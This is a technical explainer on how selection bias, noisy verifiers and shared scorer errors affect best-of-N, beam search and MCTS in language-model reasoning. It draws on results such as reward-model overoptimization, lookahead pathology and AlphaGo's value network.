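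A standard remedy in reinforcement learning, introduced in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010), uses this separation. It keeps two sets of value estimates learned from different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value, so a lucky error that gets an action picked doesn't carry over into its estimated value. Van Hasselt shows that this double estimator can underestimate the value of the best option. In the example with 16 candidates, the independent scorer's average of 1.25 is accurate for the selected candidate, but it is below the best candidate's true reward of 1.77 because the selected candidate often isn't the best one.

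Rescoring the winner with an independent evaluator doesn't by itself improve the choice, because the program still returns the same answer, with the same expected true score of 1.25. The corrected estimate is useful only if the program acts on it, for instance by rejecting the answer and sampling more. Combining the two scores before choosing can produce a better winner, but the evaluator's score for that winner is then biased too, because it influenced the selection.

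When the same model selects an output and then evaluates it, the evaluation can repeat the selection error, as an example from image generation shows. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used an image model to generate many candidates for each prompt and various scorers to choose among them. For the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, gave its highest score to an image that contained a banana. When Rawal and colleagues then used ImageReward to evaluate the images chosen by the different scorers, that image got by far the highest score.

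They hand-picked this case, but they also measured the effect over a whole benchmark, using each of three scorers both to select and to evaluate images. Scores were always highest when the same model did both. In those cases, the improvement over generating images without selection was 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. The ImageReward percentage is so large partly because its starting score was close to zero. Its average rose from 0.33 to 1.22, while images chosen by HPSv3 and VQAScore reached only about 0.65 and 0.59 on the ImageReward scale.

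Part of the difference may come from real qualities that ImageReward measures and the other two don't, rather than from selection bias. But the ImageReward score jumped to 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat for the rest of the five-minute budget, which suggests that the search had settled on a narrow type of image that ImageReward rates highly, and that ImageReward could no longer distinguish between candidates. Selecting with general vision-language models never produced the highest score on any of the three metrics, but it improved all three by 6 to 14%.

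### When the bias is harmless

An error that is the same for every candidate doesn't change the ranking, so it causes no selection bias. Partly shared errors cause less bias than independent errors of the same size. For example, a scorer that misreads the question may overrate all 16 answers together. If half of the error variance in the earlier example came from such shared mistakes, the average overestimate would fall from 1.25 to 0.72, and the winner's expected true quality would rise from 1.25 to 1.44. Correlation between different candidates' errors therefore helps selection, but correlation between two scorers' errors on the same candidate makes the second score less useful as a check.

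The bias also does no harm if the program uses the scores only to rank the candidates. In the normal case, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so the top-scored answer is the best choice available, even though its score is inflated. The inflation matters when the program uses the size of the score, for instance to decide whether to stop searching or to update the averages in a search tree.

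Scores that already allow for the scorer's errors can also avoid the bias. In the normal example, halving every score lowers the winner's from 2.50 to 1.25, which is correct on average. The halved scores are posterior means, the expected truth given everything the scorer has observed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) that when scores are posterior means, the expected score of whatever answer a program picks equals its expected truth, however hard the program optimises.

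Halving all the scores leaves the winner unchanged, but shrinking each score according to its noise can change it if some scores are noisier than others. If one answer has a score of 2 with an error standard deviation of 1, and another has a score of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, their posterior means are 1.0 and 1.2, so the second is the better choice. Smith and Winkler recommend this correction for business decisions. Ben-Haim objects that it requires probabilities for the true values and the errors, which the decision maker may not have.

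The best-fitting score in outcome training is the posterior mean, which is the probability that the answer is correct. A perfectly trained outcome scorer would therefore have no selection bias. In practice, developers can usually check only a weaker property, such as whether about 90% of all answers that score 0.9 are correct, which isn't enough to rule out selection bias in best-of-N.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are too hard for the policy ever to solve. The scorer gives 0.9 to 45% of the answers to easy questions, all of them correct, and to 5% of the answers to hard questions, all of them wrong. Nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are then correct, so the score matches the accuracy. If the program instead picks the top-scoring answer from 16 for each question, nearly every easy question has an answer that scores 0.9, but so do 56% of the hard ones. Only 64% of the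 selected answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. A check on single answers would miss this problem because it arises when each hard question has 16 chances to produce a wrong answer with a high score.

### Flipped verdicts on mathematics problems

With right-or-wrong rewards, even a few random errors can be costly. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured this with a small language model that wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. The verifier was a program that compared final answers with the answer key. Hou then flipped a set share of its verdicts at random, turning right into wrong and wrong into right:

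| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Best-of-32, exact verifier | 77.2% |
| Best-of-32, 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Best-of-32, 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| Best-of-32, 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Best-of-32, verifier checks only the format | 21.3% |

The exact verifier reaches the accuracy limit set by coverage. A verifier that is right 90% of the time scores 24 points lower, and one that is right 70% of the time does much worse than a majority vote, which needs no verifier. The verifiers all choose from the same answers, so these losses come entirely from choosing badly.

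The damage is worst on questions with few correct answers. If only one of the 32 answers is right and 10% of the verdicts are flipped, the right answer passes 90% of the time, but about three wrong answers also pass. A program that picks at random among the passing answers then returns the right one only 27% of the time. With 30% flipped, about nine wrong answers pass, and the program returns the right one 7% of the time.

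Most of this loss would not show up in the verifier's own results. If the verifier flips 10% of its verdicts, there is a 97% chance that at least one answer passes, even for a question with 32 wrong answers. The program would therefore find a passing answer for at least 97% of the questions, although only 53% of its choices are correct. With the exact verifier, it would find one for 77%, so the errors make the search look more successful.

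Hou computed each flip from the text of the answer, so checking the same answer again gives the same verdict, as it would with a deterministic learned scorer (ρ = 1). Fresh random flips on every check would be much less harmful, because a program could repeat the check and take the majority verdict. The experiment is still easier than a real search in one way, because its random flips favour no particular type of wrong answer, whereas a learned scorer may consistently overrate answers that contain the same plausible mistake.

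The same noisy verifier did far less harm as a training reward. With 10% of verdicts flipped, best-of-32 kept only 57% of the accuracy gain from selection, but two reinforcement learning runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from training. Hou's explanation is that training averages over many verdicts, so random errors tend to cancel, while best-of-N acts on a single top verdict. The training percentages are rough because the comparison had only one run with exact rewards, but the difference from selection is large.

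### When more candidates make the choice worse

In the normal example, the winner's true reward keeps rising with N only because extreme errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error size grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

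One analysis considers the answers that score above a threshold and lets the threshold rise, much as the winning score rises with N. If the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of the truth, and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the truth, the average truth of these answers falls back to that of a random answer, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If the errors have a tail thinner than any exponential and the truth has no upper limit, the average truth instead grows without limit.

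A simplified case shows how more candidates can make things worse. Suppose a scorer is exact on 99% of answers, but on the other 1% it adds errors so large and varied that the largest one always decides the winner:

| Candidates | Chance of at least one such error | Winner's expected truth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.23 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.22 |
| 1,024 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

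The best choice here is a moderate N. With 1,024 candidates, the program pays for all the extra sampling and gets an average answer.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normally distributed, and a search for unusually high-scoring text found only modest scores. Samples of this size can't reveal errors much rarer than one in 16,000, and the test measured scores rather than errors. A scorer that outputs a probability can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its scores lie between 0 and 1.

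Picking the top score can fail even when errors are light-tailed, if the size of the error depends on the true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the scorer is exact on very good and very bad answers but noisy on mediocre ones, whose true rewards lie between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the chosen answer's true reward approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. With their numbers it should approach 1, because the better mediocre answers need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. Either way, the true reward stops growing while better answers go unchosen.

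Gao and colleagues had already measured a decline in best-of-N, which they call overoptimization. Measuring it with people would have required a great many ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller scorers on its preferences, used them to choose among the policy's answers, and then looked up the winners' gold scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, following

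gold score = d(α − βd), with d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection moves the output away from the policy's usual answers, and α and β are constants fitted for each scorer. The value of d is 1.35 for 16 candidates, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

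Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors a higher score always means a higher expected truth. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in training, the scorer may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Larger scorers had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar explanation from the theory. If the errors are light-tailed, the gold score can fall only if the errors depend on the truth. Kwa and colleagues can't rule out that Gao and colleagues' scorers had heavier-tailed errors than the open scorers.

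In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment to find out how the useful number of candidates depends on the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For each scorer, they found the N that gave the highest gold score.

Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain over a random answer. If M is the number of comparisons, p the chance that a compared answer is relevant to the current prompt, and σ the spread of true rewards, the gain is at most

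σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is d² from Gao and colleagues' formula, or roughly log N − 1 for large N. Once N exceeds about five times pM, the ceiling depends only on the data, and further candidates can't raise it. More data raises it slowly. When p is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the ceiling by about 40%.

The measured peaks fit this pattern well. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so this scorer's results support strongly diminishing returns but don't establish the exact formula. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the two larger scorers. Both this experiment and Gao and colleagues' use a learned "gold" model as the truth. If the scorers share some of the gold model's mistakes, selection will look safer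 than it would to human judges.

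## How do shared errors build up in a deep search?

Best-of-N chooses once, so it introduces selection bias only once. A tree search chooses at every level and passes scores from deep nodes up to shallow ones, so an error deep in the tree can change a decision near the root. How far the error spreads depends on the backup rule, which determines how scores are passed up, and on whether the errors in scores under the same prefix are correlated.

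### Maximum and average backup

With maximum backup, a node takes the highest score among its children. With average backup, which MCTS normally uses, it takes the mean of the scores found below it.

Suppose that every prefix has four possible next steps, that all the answers are equally good, and that the scorer adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the leaves. Under maximum backup, the root ends up with the highest of all the leaf scores:

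| Depth | Leaves | Average overestimate at the root, maximum backup | Typical error at the root, average backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.77 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 64 | 2.34 | 0.13 |

Average backup has no bias here, and its random error shrinks as the tree grows. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) say that AlphaZero could combine a neural network with tree search partly because averaging lets the network's errors cancel over a large subtree. The minimax search of ordinary chess programs instead carries the largest errors to the root. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 28 of 100 games and drew the rest while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. The two programs differ in much more than their backup rules, so the match shows only that averaging was good enough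 to win.

Averaging can undervalue a prefix when its branches really differ. Half the next steps from the earlier prefix B lead to certain success and half to certain failure, so the average is 0.5, but the correct value for a program that can tell the steps apart is 1, the maximum. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes average backup as underestimating the optimal value and maximum backup as overestimating it.

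Some rules fall between averaging the children's scores and taking the best one. The rule in Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* moves gradually from averaging to taking the best as the number of simulations grows. *Generalized Mean Estimation* uses a power mean, which raises each child's score to a power p, averages the results weighted by visits, and takes the p-th root. If one child averages 0.9 over six visits and another 0.3 over four, the parent gets 0.66 for p = 1, 0.72 for p = 2 and 0.84 for p = 8. A larger p follows the best child more closely, so more of any overestimate in that child's score reaches the parent.

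### Errors shared by a whole branch

Averaging removes errors only if they are independent, and errors in the scores under one prefix usually aren't. Suppose a question gives a weekly wage and the prefix treats it as a daily one. If the scorer misses the mistake in the prefix, it will probably miss it in the completions too, because every completion contains the same line.

Split the error of each leaf under the prefix into a part u that all the leaves share and a part e that is independent for each leaf. The average of n leaf scores then has the error

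u + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

The second term shrinks as 1/√n, but u stays. Take a total error variance of 1, half of it shared:

| Leaves averaged | Typical error, all independent | Typical error, half shared | Standard error estimated from the leaves, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

More visits make the estimate steadier but don't remove the error that the leaves share. With 64 leaves, the error estimated from the spread of the scores is about 0.09, but the typical error is 0.71. An average over any number of leaves under this prefix is no more accurate than an average over two leaves with independent errors.

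Selection bias then recurs one level up, when the program chooses among prefixes. If it scores 64 leaves under each of four equally good prefixes and picks the highest-scoring prefix, it overestimates that prefix by an average of 0.73. The average overestimate would be 0.13 if the errors were fully independent.

MCTS's selection rule makes this worse because it sends most visits to the branch with the higher average. Suppose the misread branch averages 0.8 and a sound one 0.6. With the rule Q + c·√(ln N / n) and c = 0.5, only about 30 of the first 1,000 visits go to the sound branch, and only about 70 of the first 100,000. The search never stops visiting the sound branch entirely, so an exact checker at the end might still find a correct answer among its few completions, whereas a shared scorer would return a completion from the misread branch.

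*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* proves that one persistent error near the root can make a search much slower. In the 2024 paper's example, every node has two children. One branch from the root carries a misleading reward of α, and the solution lies deep in the other. If breadth-first search, which explores level by level, takes T steps to find the solution, AlphaZero's selection rule takes on the order of (αT)² steps. For α = 0.5 and a solution 11 levels down, the proof gives at least 262,000 steps, compared with about 4,000 for breadth-first search.

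Shared errors also make further completions less useful. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that a prefix's value is the right score when the program will return one completion of it. If the program is collecting answers to choose from later, the benefit of extending a prefix depends on the answers already collected. A tenth completion with the same misread wage adds almost nothing, even if the scorer gives it 0.8.

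### Comparing prefixes with finished answers

Many tree searches keep short prefixes, long prefixes and finished answers in one pool and compare their scores directly, so the scores have to mean the same thing at every depth.

Suppose a scorer is accurate on long prefixes but adds 0.15 to the score of every short one. A two-step prefix with a value of 0.5 gets 0.65 and beats an eight-step prefix with a value of 0.6. The program keeps returning to short prefixes and may run out of budget before it finishes an answer. If the scorer subtracts 0.15 instead, the program tends to follow the first long path it finds and leave the alternatives unexplored. Neither error would affect beam search, because all the candidates in a round have the same number of steps.

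Some programs adjust scores for path length, so a setting rather than the scorer determines the preference between short and long paths. *TreeThink* (2026), a software library for searching for mathematical proofs, has an option that divides a path's log-probability by its depth raised to a power α, and a larger α makes the search go deeper. For example, if a two-step path has a total log-probability of −2 and a ten-step path has −8, the short path scores higher with α = 0. With α = 1, the scores become −1 and −0.8, so the long path scores higher.

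Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared several searches that used the same policy and the same PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | What the program compares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Finished answers | 72.7% |
| Greedy search | Next steps from one prefix | 71.6% |
| Beam search, width 4 | Prefixes of equal length | 71.8% |
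| MCTS | Averages of finished-answer scores | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | Unexpanded prefixes of any length | 46.0% |

Greedy search and best-first search both extend one prefix at a time, but best-first search can jump to a prefix of a different length. Best-first search scored about 26 points lower than greedy search. It also reached fewer finished answers than the other methods, which is consistent with repeatedly returning to short prefixes. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the problem to unreliable prefix scores in general and don't separately test how calibration varies with depth. They also tried multiplying each score by the number of steps still allowed, which gave 48.1% accuracy. They intended this to favour deeper prefixes, but the formula as printed favours shallow ones.

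The measured correlation between the PRM's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because even a perfect value function is less correlated with the outcome early on, when the outcome still depends on steps the policy hasn't written.

A cap on the number of nodes at each depth would limit the harm from shared errors. Xu and colleagues use such a cap to control the size of their tree, but it also stops a search from using its whole budget on overrated short prefixes.

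### How often a greedy search loses the right path

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) calculate how errors in prefix scores can leave a search unable to reach the correct answer. They call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches that answer. They model each score as the prefix's true score plus a fixed bias of limited size and normal noise that is independent for each candidate. They assume that the noise gets no larger as the solution gets longer.

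Their first theorem concerns a greedy search, which keeps only the top-scoring prefix. Suppose there are V viable candidates and M non-viable ones. Let g be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one, measured in standard deviations of the noise and including the fixed biases. Then for any number a,

P(the program keeps a non-viable prefix) ≥ Φ(a)^V × [1 − Φ(a + g)^M]

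where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The proof sets a cutoff score. The first factor is a lower bound on the chance that every viable candidate stays below the cutoff, and the second is a lower bound on the chance that at least one non-viable candidate exceeds it. When both happen, the greedy choice must be wrong. The best bound comes from the a that makes the product largest.

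With one viable prefix among 16 and a lead of one standard deviation, the best a is about 0.22. The factors are 0.59 and 0.83, so the greedy search fails at least 49% of the time. The actual rate can be higher. In the simplest case, with no fixed bias and the same true score for all candidates of each kind, integrating over the noise gives the exact rate:

| Viable candidates among 16 | Lower bound on failure | Exact failure rate, simplest case | Failure rate of a random choice |
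|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 74% | 94% |
| 4 | 14% | 33% | 75% |
| 8 | 4% | 12% | 50% |

The scorer is equally accurate in all three rows and always beats a random choice. Only the policy changes. A weak policy writes fewer viable candidates that could get a high score and more non-viable ones that could get a high score by mistake. Joo and Klabjan conclude that a scorer has the most trouble compensating for a policy when the policy is weak and needs the most help.

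They also warn that sampling more candidates may not solve the problem, because it adds non-viable candidates along with viable ones. It does help in the simplest case. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being viable, the chance of choosing a viable one rises from 34% with 16 candidates to 48% with 64. The chance that the policy writes at least one viable candidate rises from 81% to 99.9%, so nearly all the remaining failures come from the scorer.

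These risks accumulate over the steps of a solution. Joo and Klabjan's Corollary 3 limits the chance that a search stays on a viable path. To get this limit, multiply the highest chances their bound allows at each step, then average the product over the possible searches. If eight of the 16 candidates are viable at each of ten steps, a greedy search stays on a viable path at most 65% of the time. In the simplest case, it does so 27% of the time.

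A wider beam tolerates more errors because the viable prefixes all drop out only if enough non-viable ones outrank them. When one of 16 candidates is viable, keeping four prefixes instead of one lowers the bound from 49% to 23% and the exact failure rate from 74% to 39%.

The theorem treats each loss as permanent, which is less realistic for language models than it sounds. If "viable" is taken literally, nearly every prefix is viable, because later text can retract a mistake. The bound also doesn't cover programs that can return to an earlier prefix, such as VGB. To prune permanently and safely, a program needs a check that rejects only hopeless prefixes, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that learned scorers generally can't guarantee this.

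The assumption of independent noise matters most for beam search. In greedy search, all the candidates extend the same prefix, so an error they share because of that prefix cancels when they are compared. Beam search compares continuations of different prefixes, so an error shared by the continuations of one prefix can favour all of them over the rest.

Suppose a beam holds four prefixes, only one of them sound, and the policy writes four next steps from each. All four steps from the sound prefix are viable, and their true scores are higher than the others' by one standard deviation of the scorer's noise. The program keeps the 4 highest-scoring candidates of the 16. If all the errors are independent, it loses every viable candidate 2.5% of the time, because four non-viable candidates must outrank all four viable ones. If the four steps from each prefix share a single error, it loses them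 all 45% of the time, because one lucky error is enough to fill the beam with non-viable steps. Real scorers fall between these extremes, but the example shows that a beam of four gives little protection when candidates share an error.

Joo and Klabjan model shared errors but don't include this model in their failure bounds. They assume that a scorer's error varies smoothly with the text, so similar prefixes have similar errors. They use this model to design a selection rule that avoids filling the beam with near-copies.

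### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Researchers studying game-playing programs found decades earlier that searching deeper can lead to worse moves, an effect that became known as lookahead pathology. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random.

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated the pathology in a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. Two players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, until one square is left. If that square is a 1, the player who moved last wins. The evaluator counts the ones on the remaining board, and the program backs up these counts by minimax, with each player choosing their best move.

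Nau then changed one thing. In the second version, a position's strength changes by a small amount with each move, so positions that follow from the same one tend to be similarly good. The table gives the chance of a correct move 14 moves from the end, when one of the two possible moves wins and the other loses:

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Version with related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
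| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

At depth 12, the program playing Pearl's game does no better than a coin toss, even though its evaluator gets much more accurate towards the end of the game. Choosing directly by the evaluator's count of ones is right 60% of the time with 14 moves left and 95% of the time with three left. The deeper search makes worse decisions with these more accurate scores because it treats them as exact and combines them by repeatedly taking maximums and minimums.

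Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested another suggested cause of the pathology, that wins become recognisable only at the very end. The pathology appeared when the evaluator recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree and disappeared when it could recognise some of them earlier.

The problem should be milder in language-model search than in Pearl's game, because there is no opponent and two continuations of a good prefix are usually both fairly good, as in Nau's second version. But *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) treats the same problem in searches without an opponent, and *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) examines it in searches that average scores. The second paper cites earlier work that found the problem worst in games with many branches, unrelated neighbouring positions and evaluators that give only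 a few distinct scores. Language-model search meets the first of these conditions, since a model has a great many possible next steps, and it meets the third when the scorer answers only yes or no.

A closer precedent comes from Atari games. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) added a tree search to agents that already played at a superhuman level, using each agent's own learned value function at the leaves. The search had an exact simulator of the game, so it could compute what each action would lead to. Scores still fell in many games, sometimes to the level of random play.

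The value functions were trained mostly on states the agents usually visited. A search also evaluates the results of actions the agent rarely takes, where the value errors are larger. Taking a maximum over these noisier values produces a larger upward bias. In the game Breakout, the agent and its own one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of states. Under a simplified model with normally distributed errors, Hallak and colleagues show that the extra bias of the unfamiliar branches grows roughly as √(d log A) before discounting, where d is the depth and A the number of actions. When they subtracted an estimate of this bias, scores rose steadily with depth and more than doubled in several games. This is good evidence that bias from the value function, not the search itself, caused the losses.

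*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related result for search during training. Adding search to a learning algorithm called MR.Q greatly increased the overestimation of values and lowered performance. The search chose the actions in the training data, but the update used the values of actions chosen by the policy.

### AlphaGo's second source of evidence

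AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap, didn't rely on its value network alone. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, scored each new position in two ways. The value network predicted who would win, and a fast, fairly weak policy played the game to its end, where the rules of Go determined the winner. The search then backed up the average of

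(1 − λ) × network's prediction + λ × result of the played-out game

With λ = 0.5, AlphaGo won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the network or only the played-out games. The network's predictions of the results of strong play could be wrong, while the played-out games gave exact results for weaker play. Since the two estimates had different sources of error, their average was better than either.

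If two estimates have errors of size 1 and correlation ρ, their average has a typical error of √((1 + ρ)/2). That is 0.71 for independent errors, 0.95 for a correlation of 0.8, and 1 when the errors are identical. A language-model search could copy AlphaGo's formula by completing each prefix, scoring the finished answer, and averaging that score with the prefix's own. If the same scorer rates both, misreading one line can raise both scores, and averaging them removes little of the error. With a real check on the final answer, such as running a program's tests, the second score would come from the check, as AlphaGo's came from the rules of Go.

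AlphaGo's training data also had a problem with shared labels. Silver, Huang and their co-authors first trained the value network on every position of complete games, where successive positions differed by one stone and were labelled with the same result. The network memorised games, with a squared error of 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on new positions. When they instead trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. Prefixes of the same language-model solution also share an outcome label.

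Later programs stopped playing games out to evaluate positions. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL* (2018) reports that AlphaGo Zero, which evaluated new positions with its network alone, dominated AlphaGo. A good enough value function can therefore guide a search without a second estimate at each leaf. But AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, still learned from games whose winners were determined by the rules, so its network never had to score a finished game.

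## What have experiments with guided search measured?

A search can return a wrong answer because it never generated a correct one, or because it generated one but selected another. Suppose one program generates a correct answer for 80% of problems and selects it in three-quarters of those cases, while another generates one for 64% and selects it in 15 of every 16 cases. Both are 60% accurate, but the first mainly needs a better way to select among its answers, while the second mainly needs better guidance during the search.

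When one scorer both guides the search and selects the final answer, researchers can still measure the effect of the guidance separately. They can measure coverage, the share of problems for which the search finds at least one correct answer. They can also stop the search at its first finished answer, so there is no selection step, or change the scorer that guides the search while keeping the one that selects the answer.

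### One network as guide or as judge

TS-LLM, the 2023 system of Feng and colleagues, has a shared scorer that outputs a number after every token. Feng and colleagues combined it with beam search, classic MCTS and three other searches:

- Depth-first search follows the branch with the highest value and skips branches with low ones.
- MCTS-α, modelled on AlphaZero, backs up the values of prefixes. After each round of search it commits to one step and can't take it back.
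- MCTS-Rollout backs up prefix values too, but starts every pass from the question.

If the program stops at its first finished answer, beam search, depth-first search and classic MCTS all become a greedy search by value, and the network acts only as a guide. Feng and colleagues also sampled whole answers without guidance and returned the result with the largest total reward, so that the network acted only as a judge. The policy was a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

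| Task | Policy alone | Network as guide only | Network as judge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% (98 tokens) | 52.5% (485 tokens) | 52.3% (500 tokens) |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% (76) | 64.8% (369) | 50.6% (684) |
| PrOntoQA, logical deduction | 48.8% (92) | 94.4% (126) | 83.2% (273) |

On GSM8K, the network was equally useful in either role. On the other two tasks, using it to guide the search worked better and needed about half as many tokens.

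Greedy guidance failed on a task with many more decisions. The program had to write text that a reward model would rate highly, choosing up to 64 tokens one at a time. The average reward fell from 0.32 without search to −1.30 with greedy search, but MCTS-α raised it to 2.22 with the same network. Beam search used more than three times as much computation as MCTS-α but reached only −1.07. Evidently, scores can help when a search averages them, even if acting on each score separately lowers the reward.

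When a search produced several answers, Feng and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among them: a majority vote, the answer with the highest reward, and the result with the largest total reward. The last two use the same scorer that guided the search. On GSM8K and the Game of 24, choosing among several answers helped tree search less than it helped repeated sampling. Feng and colleagues suggest that using the scorer again added little because the search had already used it. They also note that their trees contained fewer different sentences than free sampling, which explains at least part of the difference. In the Game of 24, ten answers assembled from steps in the tree reached 48.3%, while ten free samples reached 52.9% with the same scorer.

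They also varied the scorer's training data on GSM8K:

| Training solutions | Judge only, ten samples | Guide only, greedy | Guide, MCTS-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the final policy's solutions | 55.5% | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| All of the final policy's solutions | 55.3% | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| A mixture from all stages of the policy's training | 55.9% | 52.5% | 51.9% |

The differences in the first column are within the noise, so they don't clearly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that varied data makes the scorer better at judging finished answers. The clearer result is that tripling the data improved guidance by about three points but did not improve judging. A developer who tested the scorer only on finished answers would have missed this gain and stopped collecting data too early.

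Another experiment kept the policy and replaced only the scorer. The new scorer was trained on a mixture of the old data and solutions from the search itself, which were checked against the answer key. MCTS-α's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.2%. With a retrained policy, the new scorer raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. The new scorer was trained on more data as well as different data, so the gains may not have come from the source of the labels.

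### Guiding long answers in blocks

Later reasoning models write thousands of tokens with no clear division into steps. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters for such text. The researchers collected solutions to about 45,000 mathematics problems from four models, cut each solution at four random points, and had the smallest model write a completion from each cut. They then removed the problems that no completion solved, which left 2.5 million examples. The value model learned to predict, after every token of a completion, whether the answer would be correct, incorrect or too long to finish. The value is the probability it assigns to "correct".

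In the search, the policy writes blocks of 4,096 tokens. The program samples two next blocks for each partial answer and keeps the half with the highest values. At the end, the same value model weights a vote among the finished answers, so the scorer is shared. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 120 problems from four high-school competitions, with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters and a budget of 256 answers:

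| Procedure | What guides | What chooses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Nothing | Nothing | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | Nothing | Agreement | 39.7% |
| Weighted vote | Nothing | Agreement and value model | 43.2% |
| Guided search with weighted vote | Value model | Agreement and value model | 45.7% |

Plain voting accounts for 20.3 of the 26.3 points between the first row and the last. Weighting the votes adds 3.5 points, and guidance adds another 2.5, or about three problems. Unguided sampling produced at least one correct answer on 63.9% of the problems, so even a weighted vote failed to select many correct answers that the policy had written.

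Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested the guidance more directly by picking the blocks at random while keeping the search and the weighted vote. Accuracy was lower across the budgets they tried. When half of the parallel searches used random blocks and half used the value model, accuracy was roughly in between. Since the final scoring was the same each time, the difference comes from using the model as a value function.

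Another experiment kept the guided search and changed how the value model chose the answer. Guidance improved accuracy when the program used a weighted vote, but not when it returned the top-scored answer. Selection bias would produce this pattern, because the same scoring errors affect both the guidance and the final choice. A vote would be less exposed to those errors because it also requires several answers to agree. But agreement is itself useful evidence that an answer is correct, so the experiment doesn't prove that sharing the scorer caused the difference.

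This search puts little pressure on the scorer. Answers can't exceed 16,384 tokens, so the program makes at most four selections per answer, and each selection discards only half of the blocks. On the 2024 AIME, one of the four competitions, accuracy fell when blocks were smaller or each partial answer had more candidates. Some of the benefit may also come from finishing within the length limit, since the policy alone often hit it and guided answers were 12% shorter on average.

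For larger policies, guided search was compared only with a plain majority vote, so the effects of guiding and weighting can't be separated. The combined gain was 5.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 1.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter policy. On the 2025 AIME, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 7.4 points lower with guided search than with the majority vote. The value model was trained on completions from a much smaller policy, so it may have underestimated prefixes that the larger policy could finish correctly.

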